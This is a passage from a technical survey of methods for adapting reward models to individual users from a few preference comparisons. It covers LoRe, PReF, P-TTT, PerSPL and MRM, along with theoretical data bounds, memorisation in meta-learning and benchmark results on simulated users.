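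VRF also makes the training loss less sensitive where the basis functions disagree. For each comparison, let m be the weighted mean of the basis functions' reward gaps between the two answers, and s² their weighted variance. The Bradley–Terry loss uses m / √(1 + πs²/8) in place of m. If two equally weighted functions give gaps of 2 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 2.25, so the predicted probability falls from 0.62 to 0.59. The denominator is always positive, so the adjustment affects training but can't reverse the ranking of two answers.

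Lee and colleagues want a user with inconsistent choices to count as more uncertain than a consistent one. The formula for σ_u² only partly does this. The encoder assigns each comparison's variance separately, so two comparisons that point in opposite directions reduce the user's variance as much as two that agree. Conflicting comparisons do pull the mean towards the middle, which can spread the weights more evenly and so dampen the loss. The user's variance directly affects the weights only if the bases have different spreads. Otherwise, it adds the same amount to every distance, and the softmax cancels it.

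### Fitting weights without a meta-learned start

The idea of mixing shared functions comes from collaborative ranking in recommender systems, where scores form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. If tastes vary in only a few ways, a short list of weights for each user and a short list of scores for each item can reproduce the whole table. With chatbots, the items are all possible prompts and answers, which are too many to list, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the lists of item scores with functions that can score any answer.

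LoRe learns the basis reward functions φ and the seen users' weights together, by minimising

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ −log σ(w_u · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)]),

where the inner sum runs over the n_u comparisons from user u. Dividing by n_u stops people with many comparisons from dominating. For an unseen user, LoRe freezes φ and fits a new w to the support set with the same loss. The weights have to be positive or zero and add up to 1.

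Unlike MRM, LoRe fits each seen user's weights to the same comparisons that train the basis functions. It has no query set for checking during training whether weights fitted to a few comparisons work on other comparisons. LoRe doesn't learn starting weights either, but with φ fixed, the loss is convex in the weights, so a full fit reaches the same minimum loss from any start. Starting weights matter in MRM because it stops after a few steps.

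Fitting the weights fully to very little data can give extreme results. For the single comparison in the earlier worked example, with d = (−1, 2) for detail and plain wording, the best LoRe weights are (0, 1). One choice makes detail irrelevant, whereas the MRM step only reduced its weight from 0.5 to 0.311. LoRe's limits on the weights stop them from growing indefinitely. They also rule out negative weights, so LoRe needs at least two basis functions to represent people with opposite tastes.

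*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights. Its method, PReF, limits the weights with a penalty of (β/2)‖w‖². In the example, a penalty strength of β = 1 gives weights of about (−0.24, 0.47). The penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, where all answers score the same. MRM pulls them towards its starting weights, which are a better guess when the user has made only one or two comparisons because they already reflect typical tastes.

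Learning the basis functions and the weights together is harder than fitting the weights alone because the loss is no longer convex. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied a lot with the random starting point. They put the recorded choices in a table, with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. They then get starting values for both the basis functions and the weights using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few patterns, and refine them by training on the Bradley–Terry likelihood. This works best when many users have judged the same pairs, which is uncommon in ordinary chatbot use because people write their own prompts.

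The factorisation is also not unique. Doubling every basis score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, as does mixing the basis functions and adjusting the weights to match. The penalty on the weights fixes the scale, but it doesn't prevent rotations, because rotating the weights doesn't change their overall size. PReF's basis functions, like MRM's, therefore have no fixed meaning.

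PAL, an earlier method that Bose and colleagues discuss, represents each user by an ideal point, which is a mixture of shared prototype points. It ranks answers by how close they are to that ideal point. Bose and colleagues show that a second version of PAL, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of LoRe's weighted sum.

### Choosing which comparison to ask for

Most of the other methods adapt to whatever comparisons they receive, but PReF can choose them. After each answer it refits the weights and looks for the comparison whose outcome it can predict least reliably. It describes what the user has already revealed with the matrix

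H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where the sum runs over past comparisons, d is the list of basis-score differences and p is the predicted probability of the choice. A possible next comparison with differences d has an uncertainty proportional to √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d). A large value means that past answers say little about preferences in that direction.

Before any comparison in the example, every d of length 1 has an uncertainty of 1. After the choice with d = (−1, 2), the uncertainty falls to about 0.73 in that direction but stays at 1 in the perpendicular direction, (2, 1). The next question should therefore offer one answer that is 2 points more detailed and 1 point plainer than the other. The current weights give each answer even odds of being chosen, and another question that trades detail against plain wording would reveal less.

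PReF can generate such a pair instead of searching a list for one. It takes the most uncertain direction, the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, and uses a language model to write two answers, one targeting a point half a unit along that direction and the other a point half a unit the opposite way. Real answers can only approximate these targets. The guaranteed error bound also grows exponentially with the number of basis functions, but this limitation is more theoretical, and the bound doesn't affect which comparison PReF picks.

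Shenfeld and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 questions per user, a short questionnaire that people must be willing to fill in before they get much benefit. Poddar and colleagues follow a similar strategy, using VPL's uncertainty estimates to choose questions.

### Writing comparisons into fast weights

Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT; Wang and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the problem of ignored labels by building the labels into the update. In some of the reward model's layers, it uses an existing matrix W as fast weights, a small part of the network that the system rewrites for each user. Each of these layers turns its input into a list of numbers k, called a key, and multiplies k by W.

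For each past comparison, P-TTT takes the keys at the last word or word fragment of the chosen and rejected answers, where the network has processed the whole answer. It then updates the matrix:

W ← W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ.

Here η is a step size and v is a direction derived from the layer that outputs the final reward. The update is a gradient step on a simple loss. Because the gradient has this closed form, the system needs only multiplication and addition to compute the update during a forward pass, without the backward pass that MAML requires.

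The effect is easiest to follow in a network with one adapted layer. Setting v equal to the output layer's own weights, as Wang and colleagues do in part of their analysis, changes the score of a new answer with key k by

η‖v‖² Σᵢ (kᵢ,chosen − kᵢ,rejected) · k.

The score rises if the new answer is more similar to the answers the user chose than to those the user rejected. Reversing every label swaps the two keys in each bracket, so the whole correction changes sign.

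Suppose a user's one past comparison has keys (1, 0) for the chosen answer and (0, 1) for the rejected one, and η‖v‖² = 1. Two new answers, A and B, have keys (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6), so A's score rises by 0.7 and B's falls by 0.4. If the shared model scored B 0.5 above A, A now leads by 0.6. If the label were reversed, B would lead by 1.6.

Reversing the labels does not always reverse the final choice, because the shared score stays the same. If B had been 2 points ahead on the shared score, it would win by 0.9 with the original label and by 3.1 with the reversed one. The proof of exact reversal also covers only a single adapted block. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model has fast weights in every sixth layer, and the non-linear layers between them may prevent an exact reversal.

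Training still updates the shared parameters across users. It adapts W on a few comparisons, computes the Bradley–Terry loss on other pairs, and adjusts the rest of the network to produce useful keys. The inner loss is linear in W, so its second derivatives with respect to W are zero, and full and first-order MAML are equivalent for that matrix.

A drawback of the linear loss is that P-TTT's update, unlike MRM's, does not shrink when the model already predicts a choice well, so ten copies of the same comparison produce ten times the correction. Wang and colleagues use four comparisons per user. With forty, the same step size η could let the personal correction outweigh the shared judgment of quality, although developers could reduce η or divide it by the number of comparisons.

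Once P-TTT has updated the fast weights, it no longer needs the comparisons in the input. In Wang and colleagues' timing tests, which used small models and batches of 32 samples, it was 1.70 to 1.83 times as fast as in-context adaptation and 6.21 to 9.72 times as fast as fine-tuning the model for three steps on each sample. The fine-tuning started afresh for each sample, even when samples came from the same user. P-TTT can also need little storage per user, because all updates in a layer share the direction v, so the sum of the key differences is enough to reconstruct the user's matrix.

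### Adding answers that no one has judged

Personal comparisons are scarce, but a language model can write as many answers as a developer wants. PerSPL, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a shared pool of such answers, each with a prompt but no user or judgment attached. It estimates which answers each user would like and adds these estimates, called pseudo-labels, to the training data. The same answer can have a positive label for one user and a negative one for another.

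An answer in the pool has no rival to the same prompt, so PerSPL has to compare its score with scores from other prompts. The earlier example, with one pair at 101 and 100 and another at 1 and 0, shows why the Bradley–Terry loss alone is not enough for this. PerSPL therefore adds a small penalty on the average score of each labelled pair,

((r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)) / 2)².

With exact centring, the chosen answer in each pair would score 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5. The gap within each pair would stay the same, but every chosen answer would score higher than every rejected one. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss on comparisons between prompts exceeds the ordinary loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pairs' average scores.

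PerSPL then fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that it belongs to a chosen answer. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Suppose a user's chosen answers score 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, and the rejected ones score 0.1, −0.5 and −0.8. The curve is 0 up to −0.5 and 1 from 0.4 upwards. The chosen answer at −0.1 scores below the rejected one at 0.1, so the curve gives both a probability of 0.5. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, PerSPL treats an unlabelled answer that scores 0.7 as liked and one that scores −0.6 as disliked, and leaves out one that scores 0.0.

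PerSPL uses only real comparisons in the first round of training. In later rounds, it trains a fresh model on both the real comparisons and the pseudo-labels, then replaces the pseudo-labels with new ones. Its scoring part has the same structure as LoRe's, with positive weights that add up to 1. For a new user, PerSPL freezes the basis functions and fits only the weights, using the support comparisons to anchor the pseudo-labels.

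The pool of unlabelled answers adds no new information about the user. Pseudo-labels come from the model's own scores, so a confident mistake in one round becomes training data in the next. Xu and colleagues found that, without the centring penalty, using unlabelled answers made predictions for seen users worse. But centring treats every pair as half good and half bad, which is a doubtful assumption. A user may have chosen between two excellent answers or two useless ones, and the comparison doesn't show which.

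### What each method stores and computes

Avoiding gradients saves a lot of computation over fine-tuning a whole language model, but much less over fitting a few user weights. Once LoRe has the basis scores for the support answers, it fits the user weights with a small regression, which takes hardly any time. VRF's single forward pass also has to run the language model on those answers. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer VRF to LoRe, and a better reason would be that it estimates the weights more accurately from sparse data.

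| Method | Stored for each user | Computed for a new user | Gradients needed to adapt? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | User weights | One or a few steps from learned starting weights | Yes, for the weights only | Can express only mixtures of a few basis functions |
| FSPO | Comparisons as text | Nothing in advance; the model reads the comparisons when it scores an answer | No | May ignore which answer the user chose |
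| Group Preference Optimization | Comparisons, as text or embeddings | A separate transformer reads them as context | No | Designed for groups, not individuals |
| VPL | A code | One pass through the encoder | No | The code may carry no information when data is sparse |
| Neural-process rewards | A code | One pass, then an average | No | The average hides the amount of evidence |
| VRF | User weights | One pass, then distances to the bases | No | Conflicting choices do not increase the user's variance |
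| LoRe | User weights | A full fit on frozen basis functions | Yes, for the weights only | One comparison can push all the weight onto one function |
| PReF | User weights | A new fit after each chosen question | Yes, for the weights only | Users must answer a questionnaire |
| P-TTT | A change to the fast weights | One forward pass with a closed-form update | No backward pass | The correction grows with every comparison, even a repeated one |
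| PerSPL | User weights and a calibration curve | A fit to comparisons and pseudo-labels | Yes, for the weights only | The model's mistakes can become training data |

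## What theory says about the data that adaptation needs

A method has to infer everything it stores about a user from a few two-way choices. N comparisons have only 2^N possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Singh and colleagues give this count for FSPO, but the limit applies to every method. Ten comparisons can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user. If people differed in 13 independent yes-or-no preferences, there would be 8,192 kinds, and no method could identify all of them from ten choices.

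Measuring tastes more finely takes more comparisons. Placing a user on one of 16 levels for a single taste takes at least four comparisons, so ten comparisons can cover at most two tastes at that precision. Few-shot adaptation can therefore work only if people differ along few dimensions, or if a rough estimate of their tastes predicts most of their choices.

### Two weights on a circle

Suppose a user has two weights w, as in MRM, and never makes a mistake. Only the direction of w affects the user's choices, so we can represent the user as an unknown point on a circle. In each comparison, let d be the first answer's values on the two basis functions minus the second's. The user picks the first answer if w · d is positive, so each choice shows which side of a line through the circle's centre the point is on.

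The first comparison leaves half the circle. If the system then chooses every comparison so that its line cuts the remaining arc in half, five comparisons leave

360 / 2⁵ = 11.25 degrees.

Random comparisons do much worse, because some of the later lines miss the remaining arc and reveal nothing new. Five random lines cut the circle into ten arcs that average 36 degrees, but the user is more likely to be in a long arc than a short one. Measured from the user, the nearest of N random cuts is on average 180/(N + 1) degrees away on each side. The user's arc therefore averages

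360 / (N + 1) degrees,

which is 60 degrees for five comparisons. Getting the average down to 11.25 degrees would take 31 random comparisons.

A 60-degree arc is still good enough for many predictions. If the system guesses the middle of the arc, it mispredicts a new comparison only when the new line falls between the guess and the true direction. For random new comparisons, the error rate is 8.3% after five random questions and 1.6% after five well-chosen ones.

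N comparisons can't always separate 2^N kinds of user. Five comparisons fixed in advance separate users with two weights into only ten kinds, which correspond to the ten arcs. Separating 32 kinds requires choosing each comparison based on the earlier answers.

Mistakes take away much of the advantage of choosing questions well, because halving the arc means asking about pairs that the user likes about equally. For example, a Bradley–Terry user might pick the better answer 95% of the time when two answers differ exactly along the direction of the user's weights, which corresponds to a reward gap of 3. By the fifth halving question, the user lies within 11.25 degrees of the dividing line. For answers that differ by the same amount, the reward gap is then at most 3 × sin 11.25° ≈ 0.59, and the user picks the better one at most 64% of the time. The choice then gives no more than 0.06 bits of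 information, compared with one bit in the error-free case. Answers that differ more would give clearer choices, if a language model can write them.

### What a shared basis saves

Formal results extend this argument to more weights and to basis functions that the system has to learn. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, study a simplified problem in which every task is a linear regression. An input has D features, and the outcome is a weighted sum of K hidden features plus noise. The tasks share the hidden features but have different weights. The learner estimates the hidden features from M examples spread over the training tasks, then fits K weights to n examples from a new task. With high probability, the squared prediction error is at most of the order of

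DK²/M + K/n.

The first term comes from errors in the shared features and the second from fitting the new weights. Ordinary regression on the new task alone has an error of order D/n. With D = 4,096 features and K = 2, sharing makes the part of the error that depends on the new user's data 2,048 times smaller. This is the theoretical reason for storing only a few weights per user. As expected, when Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate model for each user, those models did poorly.

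Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtain a slightly better rate for an average new task, DK/M + K/n. If the two terms had equal constants, the data from a new user with n = 10 comparisons would become the main source of error once M exceeded 10D = 40,960 training examples. Both bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they describe how data needs grow but can't give a recruitment target.

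The theory also makes the demanding assumptions that every task fits the K shared features exactly and that outcomes are numbers with added noise, which carry more information than a choice between two answers. The training tasks must also vary in all K directions. If every training user weighs brevity and plain wording in the same proportion, a model can't learn from the data that these are separate tastes, and the learned features won't fit a new user who wants only one of them. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that no method can recover a direction missing from the training tasks.

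The two results differ in how much data they need from each training user. Du and colleagues' theorem for linear features requires more examples per task than there are features, which would mean more than 4,096 comparisons from each person. Tripuraneni and colleagues' theorem requires only a handful per task, as long as the number of tasks is of the order of D × K, or about 8,000 here. A handful of examples is too few to estimate any single task, but the shared features can be estimated by pooling the data from all the tasks.

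This result does not transfer directly to comparisons. The method weights each example by the square of its outcome and finds the directions that then stand out. If a choice is coded as +1 or −1, its square is always 1, so the calculation contains no information about anyone's taste. The product of two choices by the same person would contain some, which is a reason to collect at least two comparisons from every training user.

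Existing preference datasets can be far smaller than these theorems assume. In Bose and colleagues' experiments on PRISM, 643 training users supplied an average of 3.84 comparisons each, or about 2,500 in total, while even a linear basis of two functions over 4,096 features has 8,192 parameters. The bounds above therefore cannot explain any success LoRe has on such data.

One possible explanation is that the features of a pre-trained reward model differ greatly in importance. Du and colleagues have a second result for this case, which replaces the number of features with a measure of how widely the inputs vary. If a few directions account for most of the differences between answers, the effective number of features may be much smaller than 4,096. This result also limits the size of the weights instead of fixing K, much as PReF's penalty does.

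A poor shared basis causes errors that more data from the new user cannot remove. If δ measures the angle between the learned and true features, Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the new user's error by a quantity of order δ² + K/n. As n grows, K/n shrinks to zero but δ² remains. Training on the user's data alone would eventually do better in principle, but with δ² = 0.1 and equal constants, that would take about 41,000 comparisons from one person. For someone whose tastes lie outside the basis, the practical alternative is the pooled model, which might predict their choices better than badly adapted weights would.

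### More users or more comparisons from each

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many people to recruit and how much to ask of each. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* addresses this with a bound that treats the two numbers separately. Suppose m people, drawn at random from the population, each make n comparisons. For any one reward model, the gap between its average loss on these data and its true average loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

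(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + V))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. W measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V measures how much the average loss varies between people. The proof caps the loss so that it can be scaled to between 0 and 1.

Extra comparisons from the same people shrink only the W term. The table shows the bound for a 5% chance of failure, with illustrative values of W = 0.04 and V = 0.01.

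| People | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

Unlimited data from 100 people barely lowers the bound, because those 100 may not be typical of the population. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 people more than halves it. In general, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled person.

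This advice doesn't apply literally to meta-learning. The bound concerns how accurately the data measure a given model's loss, whereas training for adaptation needs a support set and a query set from the same user. Training a model to adapt to eight comparisons therefore requires at least nine from each person. It seems sensible to recruit many people and ask each for only as many comparisons as the split requires.

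The case for more users seems to conflict with a bound from Du and colleagues, which depends on the total number of training examples and not on how many tasks supplied them. The difference comes from their assumption that the training tasks already cover every direction in which a new task may vary, so more data from the same tasks keeps improving the shared features. They note that if tasks are instead drawn at random from a population, in some cases the error cannot fall faster than a rate set by the number of tasks, however much data each task supplies. Nobody can check in advance that a group of training users covers all the tastes in a population, so it is safer to rely on the case for more users.

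*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* extends its bound to choosing the best model from a large set. The bound grows with the logarithm of the set's effective size, and allowing scores to depend on the user enlarges the set. Personalisation therefore adds to the estimation error. It has no benefit when everyone agrees, but when people disagree it can lower the best achievable loss by more than it adds to the error. In the most general estimate, the logarithm grows with the product of the number of users, the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible answers, so the bound is too loose to give a useful number for a chatbot. Much tighter bounds exist for the logistic regression that fits one user's weights to frozen reward features.

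### What a learned starting point adds

None of these bounds depends on where the new user's weights start, but the starting point matters for methods like MRM that stop after a few gradient steps. Grant and colleagues used this fact in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) to interpret MAML's starting point as the centre of a prior distribution over tasks.

The interpretation is exact in a simple case. Suppose there is one weight, the support loss is a parabola with curvature h, and its lowest point is at ŵ. After s gradient steps from w₀ with step size α, the weight is

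w₀ + [1 − (1 − αh)^s] (ŵ − w₀).

With αh = 0.2, one step covers 20% of the distance from the population's starting point, w₀, to the user's own best fit. A Gaussian prior centred on w₀ would give the same result if it had four times the weight of the data. Five steps cover 67% of the distance, equivalent to a prior with about half the weight of the data. Taking few steps keeps the model close to the population's starting point, while taking more gives the user's choices more weight. For reward models the match is only approximate, because the Bradley–Terry loss is not quadratic.

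The prior helps less as the user provides more data. Suppose a weight varies across people with variance 1, and each comparison acts like a measurement of it with error variance 4. With two comparisons, the average squared error is 2 using the user's data alone, 1 using the population average for everyone, and 0.67 using the best combination of the two. With 40 comparisons, the error is 0.10 using the user's data alone and 0.09 using the combination, so the prior hardly matters.

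The benefit is an average over users, and the estimates can be worse for people with unusual tastes. For someone whose weight is 3 away from the population average, the same combination of the prior and the user's data gives an expected squared error of 4.2 after two comparisons, more than twice the error from the user's data alone. The error is larger because the combined estimate discounts such a person's choices largely as noise.

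A single centre also describes divided populations poorly. As Tripuraneni and colleagues point out, several guarantees for MAML assume that all tasks lie near one point in parameter space, whereas results on shared features don't need this. In the 70/30 population, one basis function that scores brevity is enough for everyone, with a weight of +1 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The average weight is 0.4, which fits nobody. Two groups with opposite weights still lie on one line, so a user needs few comparisons even though the groups are far apart. (MAML may still adapt well here, as it did on Finn and colleagues' sine waves, but those guarantees would not explain it.)

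Lee and colleagues criticise earlier factorised methods because they estimate each user's weights in isolation. Their method, VRF, uses a mixture of Gaussians as its prior, with one Gaussian for each basis function, so the prior can have a separate peak for each common kind of taste. Such a prior better suits a population with divided tastes, provided the peaks correspond to real groups.

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* found that MAML owes most of its success to shared features, which suggests that the starting point may matter less than the basis. The calculations above also suggest this for users with more than a few comparisons. Reducing 4,096 weights to two divides the new user's term in the bound by 2,048, while a good prior in the one-weight example lowers the error after ten comparisons from 0.40 to 0.29. A well-trained basis with an ordinary fit, as in LoRe, might therefore do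 nearly as well as MRM, but confirming this would require testing both on the same people's choices.

Features from a pooled reward model may not be good enough for adapting to individual users. If half the users like humour and half dislike it equally strongly, humour has no average effect on their choices, so representing it doesn't reduce the pooled loss. Fitting weights for each user afterwards can't recover a quality that the features leave out. Learning the features from data that identifies each user avoids this, because humour then helps to predict the choices of both groups.

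### Offsets that comparisons cannot fix

A user's comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. The scores can also include an offset that differs for each prompt and user, and this offset remains unknown however many comparisons the user makes. A better starting point or more training users would not reveal it either.

Xu and colleagues measure the consequence with two kinds of accuracy. Pairwise accuracy, the standard test, compares the chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt. It is 100% for their two pairs, which are scored 101 and 100, and 1 and 0. The second kind compares every chosen answer with every rejected answer, including those to other prompts. It is 75%, because one of the four comparisons is wrong: the chosen answer with a score of 1 ranks below the rejected answer with a score of 100. A model can therefore have perfect pairwise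 accuracy while its scores are misleading across prompts.

The offset doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. It matters when a system applies one threshold to all prompts, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to show. PerSPL's centring penalty sets the offset by convention. To measure it, a developer would need another kind of feedback, such as asking users to rate single answers or to say which of two answers to different prompts served them better.

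### Memorising the training users

A meta-learner can also reach a low training loss without learning to adapt. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin et al., 2019) shows that this happens when the input alone is enough to identify the training task, so the model can solve the task without using the support set.

When users write their own prompts, a model is likely to learn to ignore their support sets. Suppose one training user asks only about cooking and prefers long answers, while another asks only about law and prefers short ones. A model could learn to favour long answers about cooking and short answers about law, and so predict both users' query sets perfectly without using their support sets. Holding back a query set doesn't prevent this, because its prompts come from the same user and cover the same topics. A new user who asks about cooking but likes short answers would get long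 ones, whatever comparisons that user supplied.

A memorising model ignores a user's few choices, whereas a model that overfits the support set relies on them too heavily. Memorisation can occur even when the model stores only a few weights per user, since a shared basis function can itself reward length in cooking answers and brevity in legal ones, with the same weight for every user. Tests on new prompts from seen users could miss the problem, so a developer has to test on unseen users whose tastes don't follow the topic. The developer can also replace a user's support set with someone else's and see whether the predictions change.

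The remedy is to have users with different tastes judge the same prompts and answers. If half prefer the long answer and half the short one, the prompt doesn't indicate which answer a given user prefers, and a model that ignores the support set cannot get its average loss below 0.69. Singh and colleagues draw on Yin and colleagues' work in designing their artificial training data. In their review-writing task, users differ in whether they want reviews to be positive or negative, and concise or verbose, so the model has to infer from the comparisons which kind of user it is serving. With real users, this means asking people to judge answers to some prompts they did not write, and their choices may then be a weaker guide to what they want from their own conversations.

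## Experiments with simulated users

A simulated user is an artificial user whose choices come from a formula or a language model. Researchers can easily generate thousands of comparisons from such a user. They also know exactly what the user prefers, so they can check whether a method has learned those preferences. But they have to decide in advance how tastes vary between users, and theory suggests that few-shot adaptation depends heavily on this variation.

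### How to build a user

| Benchmark | What defines a user | Where the judgments come from |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Random weights on ten reward models | The reward models' scores |
| HelpSteer2 mixtures | Random weights on five qualities | Human ratings of each quality |
| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | One quality out of two or four | Ratings in UltraFeedback, a public dataset |
| FSPO's Roleplay | A written description of a person | A language model that reads the description |

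In PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models score each answer, and a user's score is a weighted sum of the ten. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random positive numbers that add up to 1. A smaller value of its parameter α concentrates a typical user's weight on fewer models. If we pick a model at random twice, in proportion to a user's weights, the chance of getting the same one both times is on average 55% at α = 0.1 and 99% at α = 0.001. At the lower setting almost every user follows a single reward model, so users disagree more and personalisation matters more.

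HelpSteer2 contains about 7,000 answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Xu and colleagues create users with invented tastes by drawing random weights for these five qualities. No weight is negative, so no simulated user prefers the less verbose of two answers that have equal ratings on everything else. The simulation therefore excludes a simple disagreement that is easy to imagine among real users, between people who like short answers and people who like long ones.

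In both benchmarks a user is exactly a weighted sum of shared scoring functions, with positive weights that add up to 1. LoRe and PerSPL assume the same formula, so the tests measure how well a method recovers the formula from limited data, not whether it describes people. On HelpSteer2 with α = 0.1, PerSPL uses five basis functions, one for each quality that the users weigh. On PersonalLLM it uses only two and still predicts over 95% of choices, which suggests that the ten reward models differ from each other in only a few ways. That would make few-shot adaptation easier, but it isn't evidence about human taste.

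UF-P-2 is simpler still. One type of user always prefers the answer rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds a type that cares only about following instructions and a type that cares only about truthfulness.

### Four comparisons from one of two users

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared P-TTT, their fast-weights method, with eight others. All the methods used the same small language models and received four comparisons from the user before each prediction. The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of some of the methods with a half-billion-parameter model.

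| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| In-context adaptation | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

P-TTT came first on all three benchmarks, and again when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a one-billion-parameter model. With that model, its lead over MRM on UF-P-2 was smaller, at 74.5% against 70.7%.

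The gain over the pooled model depends heavily on the benchmark. A pooled model averages 50% on pairs where two equally common types of user disagree, so its accuracy of 49.9% on UF-P-2 suggests that the test consists almost entirely of such pairs. Personalisation would add much less in a population that agreed about most answers, even if the method identified each user's taste perfectly.

UF-P-2 also doesn't test adaptation to new types of user, which is what matters to a provider. The same two types appear in training and testing, and only the prompts are new. If the two types disagree on nearly every pair, one of the four comparisons is enough to identify the user's type, because simulated users make no mistakes. Lack of information about the user therefore can't explain why P-TTT still gets a quarter of the predictions wrong. Either it makes poor use of the comparisons or its small language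 model is poor at judging how honest or helpful a new answer is.

MRM did much worse with four types of user than with two. Its lead over the pooled model fell from about 20 points on UF-P-2 to 1 point on UF-P-4 (4 points with the larger language model). P-TTT's lead also shrank, from 25 points to 6, partly because the pooled model scores higher on UF-P-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that mixing a few shared functions limits what MRM can represent. If they kept MRM's usual two basis functions, users could differ along only one scale, which suits two types better than four.

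They also removed parts of P-TTT to see what its accuracy depends on. When they replaced the update based on the user's choices with one designed to predict the next word, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%, the same as the pooled model's. Rewriting weights at test time therefore helps only if the update reflects which answer the user chose.

### Reversing the labels

In-context adaptation gives the model the same choices written out as text, but in this test it barely beat the pooled model. Wang and colleagues used a label-reversal test to find out why. They took predictions that a model had got right and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the user's past comparisons, without changing the wording of any prompt or answer. Then they checked whether the model predicted the opposite choice.

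A swap doesn't always imply that the user would choose differently, so they kept only the cases where it did. In those cases, at least one simulated user fitted the altered history, and every user who fitted it preferred the other answer. This check requires a complete list of possible users and their tastes, which is available only in a simulation.

On average, the in-context models changed 14% of their initially correct predictions, and P-TTT changed 78%. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the in-context model's rate from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4.

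These percentages are less independent of the accuracy results than they look. Imagine a model that uses the labels perfectly in a share f of cases and otherwise ignores the user. On pairs that divide two types evenly, its accuracy is a = (1 + f)/2. Only the correct predictions that rely on the labels will change when the labels do, and they make up a share

2f / (1 + f) = 2 − 1/a

of all its correct predictions. An accuracy of 53.3% implies that about 12% should change, and an accuracy of 75.4% implies 67%. A model that does little better than chance must have a low rate, since most of its correct predictions were lucky guesses. P-TTT's high rate is also partly built into its update rule. What the test adds is a diagnosis. The in-context models were failing because they hardly used the labels, and not because they misjudged the new answers.

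The models did use the rest of the context. On the UF-P-2 training data, adding the past comparisons raised the smaller model's accuracy from 48% to 97%, but it reached only 53% on new prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on cues such as the user's earlier questions. The data makes this easy because each training example has its own random draw of four comparisons from a pool of 100. With about 3.9 million possible draws and only 7,516 examples, the four prompts alone nearly always identify the example, so a model can memorise the correct choice without learning anything about the user. This is a form of the memorisation problem that Yin and colleagues described.

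The result is only weak evidence against in-context adaptation in general. Meta-learning is meant to learn from many users, and UF-P-2 has two. The language models were also tiny by current standards, and the comparison did not include FSPO, which trains a larger model on many more users.

### A learned starting point against an ordinary fit

Comparing MRM with LoRe can show how much learned starting weights add to a shared basis, because only MRM has them. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues tested both methods alongside PerSPL, which adds answers that nobody has judged. All three used the same frozen features from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with eight billion parameters. The table shows pairwise accuracy for unseen users, who each supplied nine comparisons on PersonalLLM and ten on HelpSteer2.

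| Method | PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | HelpSteer2, α = 0.1 | HelpSteer2, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, no further training | 82.4 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Pooled model, trained on the benchmark | 89.0 | 81.8 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| MRM | 92.0 | 86.1 | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| LoRe | 94.0 | 91.2 | 70.1 | 64.8 |
| PerSPL | 95.5 | 92.6 | 71.2 | 65.0 |

LoRe beat MRM on PersonalLLM by 2 points, and by 5 when users were more extreme. On HelpSteer2, MRM was 0.8 points ahead at one setting and 0.2 behind at the other, while each method's results typically varied by 0.4 to 1.0 points between runs. MRM's learned starting point therefore gave no consistent advantage. The average user is a poor starting point when almost every user follows only one reward model, which may explain why LoRe's lead on PersonalLLM grew. But the two methods tied on HelpSteer2 at α = 0.01, where users were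 nearly as extreme.

Small differences in this table may have little to do with the methods. Xu and colleagues also ran PerSPL without its two additions, the unjudged answers and the penalty that centres the scores. This reduced version has the same scoring part as LoRe and learns from the same comparisons, yet it reached 71.1% for unseen users on HelpSteer2 at α = 0.1, one point more than LoRe. Training choices can evidently matter as much as the difference between LoRe and MRM. With the centring penalty in place, the 50,000 unjudged answers added only 0.2 points for unseen users at that setting and 0.4 at α = 0.01, and both gains could be due to chance.

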